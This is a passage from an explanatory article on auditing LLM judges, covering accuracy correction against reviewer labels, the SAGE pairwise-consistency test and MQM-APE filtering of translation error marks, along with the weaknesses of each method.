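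An auditor can use the same method to correct a judge's measured accuracy. The original labels replace the cheap scores, and the reviewers' labels replace the expensive ones. Suppose a judge agrees with 86% of all the original labels. In the random sample, it agrees with 85% of the original labels and 93% of the reviewers' labels. The estimate with λ = 1 is 86 + (93 − 85) = 94%. This works even if the judge and the original raters share mistakes, because the reviewers can find those mistakes in the sample, but it still depends on the reviewers being right.

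### Checks that need no gold labels

Some tests of a judge don't use human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called SAGE, which measures whether a judge is consistent. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares six answers in pairs and sees every pair in both orders. The first measure is the share of pairs on which its verdict changes with the order. The second is the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking without contradictions, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

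When all six answers came from the same model and were therefore similar in quality, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the pairs. On complex tasks, human reviewers were inconsistent on about a third of pairs.

An inconsistent judge must be wrong at least some of the time, unless the answers are so close that either verdict is reasonable. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer, or always penalises "policy rate", would be consistent enough to pass both tests almost perfectly and still be a bad judge. SAGE's results correlate strongly with accuracy on LLMBar and RewardBench 2 across thirteen models, which suggests that it measures more than consistency. However, both benchmarks rely on gold labels, so this evidence depends on the kind of labels that SAGE is meant to replace.

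Another test checks individual error marks by correcting the marked text. In *MQM-APE* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a language model marks errors in a translation and corrects each one separately. The same model then compares each corrected version with the original, in both orders, and keeps the mark only if the correction improved the translation. In "The bench has lowered its interest rates on Tuesday", changing "bench" to "bank" clearly improves the sentence, so the mark stays. A mark on "interest" would be removed, because no replacement would help.

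Lu and colleagues filtered the error marks that eight models made on WMT's 2022 data. Filtering improved every model's agreement with human raters on single segments, but by at most 1.5 points. The overlap with human marks also improved slightly, although for every model, human raters had marked at most 21% of the text that the model still marked after filtering. Human labels were the standard here, so some of the remaining mismatch may be errors that the raters missed.

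The test can't find missed errors, because it only checks existing marks. It may also keep a mark on a correct but clumsy phrase, since a more elegant version is still an improvement. A correction sometimes fixes other mistakes in the same sentence, which makes a false mark look justified.

Using one model for all three jobs adds another weakness, because a model that wrongly objects to "policy rate" will mark the phrase, replace it and then prefer its own version. To test human marks this way, an auditor could have one translator make the repairs and another compare the versions without knowing which was the original. The audit would still miss the false mark if both translators also disliked "policy rate".
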